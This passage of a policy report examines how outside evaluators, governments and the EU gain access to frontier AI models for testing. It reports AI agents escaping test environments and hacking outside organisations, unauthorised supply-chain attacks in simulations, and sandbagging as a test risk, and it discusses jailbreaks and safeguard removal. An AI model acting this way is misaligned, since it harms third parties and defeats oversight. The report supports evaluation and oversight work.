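| What followed a breach? | Facebook closed the accounts | The company can enforce the secrecy agreement | The researcher loses protection |

A researcher who criticises a company can lose access, because nothing in these arrangements obliges the company to readmit them. It is harder to show that this happens often. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, one of the proposal's supporters said that less well-connected researchers also feared losing the chance of a job at these companies. That fear could lead them to soften their criticism even if no company ever retaliated.

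### One report for every affected company

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but reporting it to one company does not warn the rest. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a coordinated system with three parts, according to MIT News: a standard form for reporting flaws, channels at the big AI companies for receiving reports, and a way to share information about flaws between companies.

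A working demonstration, FLARE-AI, followed in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduce it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool asks for six pieces of information and up to 30 optional ones, then suggests which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the flaw report. So far it sends reports directly to only a few organisations that have agreed to take them.

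Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further by creating an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and government body at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited time. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. A clearinghouse would stop one company from suppressing a finding, but its collection of working jailbreaks would tempt thieves.

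### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model, reportedly in part because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter protesting the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They worried that it would weaken cyber defences, since defenders use the same models to find flaws.

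After the government lifted the restriction, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers who report a jailbreak can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its better terms to government pressure, which seems right, since the programme covering those weapons kept its stricter terms. But the episode could make other developers less eager to receive reports, now that a single jailbreak can get a product taken off the market.

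U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create a public database of AI incidents and let qualified outside experts test models in a secure government facility. The facility's terms could limit what these experts publish, to protect classified or company information.

In the House, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would have the government's standards institute, NIST, support voluntary reporting and a national database of flaws. The bill's definition of a flaw includes unsafe behaviour that involves no hacking and has not yet harmed anyone. But its substitute text does not protect people who report flaws from lawsuits or account bans.

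## Government testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before their public release, sometimes with the safeguards off. Researchers who use ordinary accounts have to wait for the release and then work around the safeguards. Neither agency can legally demand a model, so both depend on agreements negotiated with the companies. In autumn 2026 the White House persuaded six companies to promise outside audits as well, and members of Congress proposed laws that would make access compulsory.

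### How the agreements work

Both countries announced their testing bodies around the time of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. By May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested leading models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. That month it announced that it was opening an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with its American partner.

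In August 2024 the American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two governments then ran their first joint tests before release, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later on OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December 2024, when customers were already using the models.

The developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the government's testers run the model remotely. This is mostly black-box access, but to a version that customers can't get. If a model with safeguards refuses to attack a network, testers learn only that the safeguards worked that time. The developer has to switch the safeguards off for testers to learn what a criminal could do after getting past them, or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

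The results also depend on which version the developer supplies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at another point in its development. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint did better and was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute was then using. A test of one checkpoint can therefore understate what the developer will have a few weeks later.

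Britain's AI Security Institute chooses its own tests, within a remit set by the government. In 2025 it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", which it described as a sign of a clearer and more focused remit. That remit steers it towards questions about models' capabilities, such as hacking, and away from questions about products, such as how many users a chatbot has harmed.

### What remains secret

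AISI has said since 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. This is sensible, and AVERI hid its prompts from Google for the same reason. AISI also withholds commercial secrets and information that could threaten national security.

Secrecy about the agreements themselves is harder to defend. The American body announced its 2024 agreements without publishing their text. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders rarely see the terms of deeper access, and this applies to governments as well as private evaluators. Without the terms, a reader cannot tell whether a company may ask for changes to a report or how long it may delay one.

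Some results also stay between the company and the government. The UK government (2025) says the British institute helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. This help can make products safer without publicity, but if a company decides not to fix a weakness, the public may never hear of it.

The US government's testing center no longer publishes its reports on how safely AI systems perform. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that members of Congress were asking why by August 2026. Officials had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial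 intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### The December 2026 test of OpenAI's models

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its hardest cyber test so far, which it ran on three OpenAI models in a cyber range, a simulated company network where people or models can practise attacks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, named Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

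Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weakness planted by the designers for the model to find, and it follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way in and use it without human help.

OpenAI supplied the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin reports that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model.

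| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost | OpenAI's own cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | Critical |

Time is an important part of access. Twelve consecutive runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have fitted into four days, so the institute must have run several at once. If OpenAI had allowed only one day, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra would still have finished, but a typical run of GPT-6 Astra would not, and GPT-6 Astra would have looked much less dangerous than it was. Money mattered less, since all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 at the median price, far less than five months of specialists' work on the range.

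The institute published the success rates, times and costs, along with two facts that weaken the result: nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the test does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company's network. The customer would have to defeat the safeguards, and the company's security staff might notice the attack.

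### How the result bore on OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rates the risks of its own models. OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber rating, Critical, if the model can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended systems that society depends on;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

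Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. GPT-6 Astra then became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched that model in November. AISI's results appeared after both decisions, and the institute concluded that they supported OpenAI's view.

These results support the second condition better than the first. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models got into a hardened network by routes that nobody had prepared for them. But the test used only one simulated network, so it cannot show what the models would do to "many" real ones.

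The number of runs was enough for the purpose. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², which is about 5% for p = 0.78. A success rate much below 78% on this network is therefore unlikely. More runs would have narrowed the range but would not have shown how well the result carries over to other networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at High, never completed the range. The outside test thus separated the models at the same point as OpenAI's ratings did. If all three models had succeeded, either the range would have been too easy or OpenAI would have rated the older model too low.

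However, this was an easy case for a voluntary agreement, because OpenAI had already chosen its most serious rating and AISI had no reason to contradict it. A harder case would be if a company rated a model as safe enough to release and AISI disagreed. AISI could warn the company and the public, but it could not stop the release.

An earlier disagreement with OpenAI suggests that the AI Security Institute can at least publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. On 28 September the institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's previous models. Both statements could be true, since the tests were different. The institute's finding was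 bad publicity for OpenAI, but six weeks later the company still let the institute test its next model before release.

In response to the December result, Britain's NCSC also told organisations to reassess their defences immediately, even though OpenAI's customers could not use the model without its safeguards. Governments have reason to want early access so that they can give such warnings, because other developers may soon build equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

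### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

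1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from breaking into systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
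4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditor would examine a company's controls as well as its models, which could matter a great deal. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor could not have discovered those warnings by testing a model, and would have needed outside-the-box access to messages, documents and staff.

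The companies have not publicly committed to any minimum level of access for their auditors. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to the findings.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord's text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow.

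At first the accord had no deadlines either. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". On 3 December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each should form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

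These deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in their own outside evaluators before the deadline, so they may be able to comply without changing much.

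| | UK test of the Astra models | US center's agreements | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company open? | Models with cyber safeguards off, one of them before release | Major new models, before and after release | Whatever the company grants its auditor |
| Who set the questions? | AISI, with advice from the NCSC | The center | The accord names the controls to check; company and auditor settle the details |
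| Who could refuse? | OpenAI | The company | The company |
| Who controlled publication? | AISI, on terms that are not public | The government, which has stopped publishing | The company; the auditor reports to its board |
| What followed a breach? | No public penalty; either side could end the cooperation | No public penalty | No penalty |

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for compulsory testing that were before Congress in the first week of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Under any of them, a developer could no longer keep a model from government testers by declining to cooperate. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

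| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | House bill, recently revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

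The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The regulator could examine a model and block it if it was dangerous, but developers would have no federal standard to meet beforehand. Tests could therefore change as quickly as the models do, but developers and the public wouldn't know what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that refused access could not sell the model, because release would require approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June, for instance, the government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 without any such law. A licensing system could at least give companies published criteria and a procedure. However, it focuses on release, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing.

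The SAFE AI Act addresses that gap most directly, through embedded evaluators who work inside a developer's offices or systems. They could watch a model during development and might learn of an ignored warning while it still mattered. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on Zero Energy were very different, all appeared within a much shorter period.

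None of the three is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The FRONTIER Act has been introduced as H.R. 9925, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, presented its July version as a possible first comprehensive federal framework. The SAFE AI Act has not been introduced, though it has one Republican backer, Maloy.

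Developers are also trying to shape the rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. A company that voluntarily opens its models to evaluators may still resist giving the government power to act on the evaluators' findings.

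### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access has been much faster than the EU's legal route to private social media data. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch and published the results less than three weeks after testing ended. Because AISI cannot punish developers and will help them fix weaknesses, they have less reason to hide weaknesses from it than from a regulator that may block the product. Switching off safeguards takes cooperation from the developer's engineers, and a company under legal compulsion might do only the minimum.

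Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can stop cooperating at any time, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the Zero Energy range in future, but the results so far cover only OpenAI's, so nobody can yet use the range to compare OpenAI with Google or Anthropic. A legal duty to cooperate would last through changes of management and apply to companies that would rather not volunteer. The European Union already has powers to compel cooperation from developers of general-purpose models.

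Compulsory testing might not tell the public more. A government that obtained a dangerous model by law might classify what it learned. Senator Warner's proposal for testing in a secure government facility allows limits on what outside experts publish. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. But a government could publish a success rate and a risk rating, as AISI did, without revealing the method.

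Competence is a more serious worry. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large team and expert partners, yet it made a setup error in its most important test of the year. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An AI agent also behaved in unauthorised ways during one of AISI's cyber tests, and in October the institute described how it had since tightened security and what work remained. These mistakes did limited damage partly because AISI only gives advice. If a company needed a pass to release its product, a faulty test could let a dangerous model through or delay a safe one for months. The American center, which has a much smaller budget and no permanent leader, is not equipped to run tests that decide whether a model can be released.

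The strongest objection to compulsory access in the United States concerns political control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, under two of the president's advisers. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that moving closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes a Cabinet so divided over AI that the new task force has to reconcile its factions. If the government had the power to approve models, whichever faction prevailed could use it to favour one company or punish another.

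Yet the center came under this pressure while its testing was still voluntary. Congress had not set a fixed term for its director or required it to publish, so officials could replace its leaders and halt its reports without changing any law. A statute could do both. The US government already works this way on car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, publish the results and set standards that manufacturers have to meet. If Congress let the center demand models but didn't protect its independence, the White House would gain access to every developer's unreleased models, and the public might still learn nothing about them.

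## The European Union's AI Act: access as a legal duty

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine it for refusing. American legislators are still debating similar powers. The rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and are strictest for the most advanced ones. Only the Commission and experts it appoints can use the Act to get access to a model. It gives academics no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets them request a platform's data.

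Until 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only engage informally with developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web.

### Documents first, then the model

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out two steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the law. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states, on either of two grounds:

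- the documents were not enough to show whether the developer complies;
- the model is one of the most advanced, and the office wants to investigate a "systemic risk" to the EU.

Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, along with the fines for not complying.

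Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further. The Commission can ask for access to the weights and the servers that run the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Its access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also set a minimum speed, so a developer cannot meet the requirement with a connection too slow for testing.

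Another provision lets the Commission order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. AVERI needed a secure enclave to hide its prompts from Google, but the Commission can order Google not to log them. An order doesn't guarantee that the company will comply, so an enclave could still be useful.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against firms such as Apollo Research, which have much of the relevant experience because they test models for developers, but it doesn't automatically exclude them. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to act on the objection.

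In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for "significant improvements" to the draft of these rules. The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### What refusal costs

Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers up to €15 million, or up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover for those with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine them for breaking the Act's rules, but also just for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or failing to provide access to the model.

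A developer that expected a very bad result might still prefer a fine to granting access, but it could also lose the European market, because Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. The developer could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

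The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. The AI Office also has limited staff. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. The EU also faces diplomatic pressure. After it fined Google about $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

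Until August 2027, the AI Office will not supervise models released before 2 August 2025, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). These models include GPT-4o, which generated most of the replies in the delusion logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

### What the Code of Practice promises

The Commission will probably examine few models itself. For routine testing, the EU relies on developers to bring in outside evaluators under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it obeys the Act, and the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine.

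The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their most advanced models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a developer can skip this evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

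Both exceptions have sensible uses. Repeating a full evaluation for every small update would waste the time of the few evaluators there are, and a company cannot hire evaluators if none are available. But the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the first exception depends partly on benchmark scores, and models with similar scores can behave differently. For example, OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. The second exception depends partly on the developer's conduct, since a low fee or an impossible deadline would also make evaluators hard to find.

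The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers outside evaluators. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta has not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU, but they must show compliance in another way.

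Signatories also have to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code does not specify what is appropriate for a particular model. Appropriate measures may follow "best practice" (the methods developers generally accept as best), the more advanced "state of the art", or something more innovative still. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that signatories will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

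### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define "appropriate" in terms that a developer and an evaluator could check. They separated access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They defined three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched them to the Code's three standards.

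| | AL1 ("best practice") | AL2 ("state of the art") adds | AL3 ("more innovative") adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including raw reasoning, versions saved during training, a version that doesn't refuse, and filters switched off | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, and the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, retraining towards any goal, and direct tests of the filters |
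| Training data | Topics left out, and potentially dangerous topics included | Nothing more | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected them |
| Product set-up | Hidden instructions, tools and permissions | Settings and connections to other software | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
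| Safeguards | A list, with the filters' design and performance | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, when the result decides a release |

Charnock and colleagues chose 20 business days because the Code describes that as long enough for most evaluations. Developers had often allowed much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, for example. Even in November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. With so little time, evaluators can try known jailbreaks and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

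A developer can partly make up for limited access in one dimension by giving more in another. For instance, an evaluator who can see output probabilities doesn't have to run a test as many times. But extra documents are of little use to someone with no time to read them, and a hidden backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even with full information about the training data.

Matching the levels to the Code is the most debatable part of the paper. Charnock and colleagues inferred current practice from public documents and acknowledge that developers may grant more access privately. Their reading allows AL1 for some models, while the Code says that the state of the art will often be necessary. By their own definitions, the Code's wording would make AL2 the usual starting point for a model whose risks are in doubt. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create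 significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain.

The Future of Life Institute's summary names activations and gradients as examples of the access that evaluators should get under the Code, but Charnock and colleagues place full access to them at AL3, because outside evaluators had not yet tried methods that use them on closed commercial models. That fairly describes practice in January 2026, but it also shows the weakness of a standard based on practice, since withholding activations remains best practice if every developer does it.

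### One test at each level

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The test has 300 multiple-choice questions about why laboratory experiments fail, each with four possible answers. The model gets 30% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It may lack the knowledge to help, but it could also be refusing to answer, concealing its abilities, or responding badly to the way the evaluator asked the questions.

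At AL1, the evaluator can repeat the test with the filters off, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The evaluator can also test versions saved during training. If an earlier version scored 60%, the later drop needs an explanation. The developer's list of excluded topics might provide one, for example if the company removed virology papers from the training data before a final round of training.

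AL2 lets the evaluator measure the model's answers more precisely. If the model picks the right answer to one question with probability p, the typical error in estimating p from n attempts is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gives a particular answer with probability p = 0.3, an estimate of p from 20 attempts has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take 2,100 attempts. An evaluator with access to output probabilities can read p directly from a single attempt if the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning it writes in that attempt, so the evaluator still needs many attempts.

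Retraining is the more powerful tool at AL2. The evaluator could train the model on a few hundred similar questions with their answers, then test it on new ones. A rise in its score from 30% to 65% would suggest that the model already contained much of the relevant knowledge, since so few examples can't add much virology.

At AL3, the evaluator can also search the activations for signs that the model recognises a correct answer it doesn't give. Gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, help find prompts that would get the model to give that answer. The developer's full test reports would show whether its own staff had got a higher score. If all of this evidence still supported the 30% score, the evaluator could be fairly confident that the model lacked the knowledge. But even a high score would not show that a beginner with the model's help could succeed in a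 real laboratory.

### Protecting the model from its evaluators

Deeper access carries risks of its own. The version of a model that doesn't refuse could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Output probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use:

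- developers keep the weights on their own servers and let evaluators work through an API;
- accounts expire automatically and open only what each evaluator needs;
- different people handle different parts of the work;
- logs record who connected and what they did;
- evaluators sign secrecy agreements, and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), an earlier paper co-written by one of the same researchers, describes on-site work as the best format but not yet feasible, so it focuses on remote evaluation. Since then, evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

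The logs help a developer notice an evaluator who is stealing the model, but they also show the developer what the evaluator is testing. The Commission can switch logging off, which would remove this protection against theft. The implementing regulation limits that power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a theft.

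### The agents that got out

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers concerns incidents that occurred while developers were testing their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

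Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The Commission was therefore asking how the companies let outsiders test their models, as well as how the agents escaped.

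The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had taken the first of the two steps with these companies, and had not said that it would test their models itself.

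It may also lack the authority to punish them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

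The lawyers' reading of the definition is the plainer one, at least for models that were not yet on sale, but a court may have to decide. The Commission also says that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act ignored a model until its release. An exemption for research is also harder to defend when the research affects others outside the laboratory, and these agents broke into other organisations' systems.

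The answer affects access as well as fines. If the exemption applies, the Commission could not compel a developer to give access to a model still in testing, when an outside warning could prevent the most harm. Britain's AI Security Institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch only because OpenAI agreed. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the Code's signatories probably have to give evaluators access before release, which would partly fill this gap.

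### Who asks, and who gets to know

| | Commission evaluation under the Act | Outside evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What must the developer open? | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to its employees' level of access | "Appropriate" access, information and time |
| Who sets the questions? | The Commission, within the Act's two grounds | The developer and its evaluator, within the Code's list of risks |
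| Who can refuse? | Nobody without risking a fine | The developer, if an exception applies |
| Who controls publication? | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | It depends on the contract between developer and evaluator |
| What follows a breach? | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and possibly removal from the market | The Code is voluntary, but the Commission can fine a breach of the Act |

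Outsiders can influence what the Commission asks through its scientific panel, most of whose members are academics. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to evaluate it. A third of the members can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission still decides whether to act. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints, but independent researchers and harmed users have no similar route.

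The list of systemic risks also limits which questions can be investigated. It suits tests of what a model could do, such as the virus test. A study of chatbots and delusion would have to count as an inquiry into harmful manipulation or fundamental rights, and the Commission would need access to users' conversations as well as the model.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, whereas vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act must publish their results. A developer facing a fine gets every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with secrets removed, and at least 21 days to reply. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file. Everyone else depends on what the Commission chooses to announce. It would probably publicise a fine, as it did with X's, but if an evaluation led a developer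 to fix a problem quietly, the public might never know.

Some of this secrecy protects the public, but it also covers basic facts. The European Commission publishes the names and declared interests of its scientific panel, and it disclosed that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. But when Virkkunen announced the first information requests in Dublin five days later, she did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic.

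## Chatbot conversations: who may study a product's effects on its users

The European Commission can order a developer to open a model for testing, but the model contains no record of what happened to its users. That evidence is in users' conversations, which are probably the hardest data to share because they are intimate and valuable to the company. They show what customers want, and a rival could train a model on them. The European right to platform data will not cover ChatGPT until January 2027.

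Outsiders have had to find other ways to study chatbot conversations. Anthropic has let a few researchers query its users' chats, newspapers have won access in court to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and US regulators have demanded information. Other researchers have used donated chats or simulated users. It is hard to tell with any of these methods whether long conversations make delusions worse.

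### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that each 0.15% share is about 1.2 million people a week, though some people belong to more than one group.

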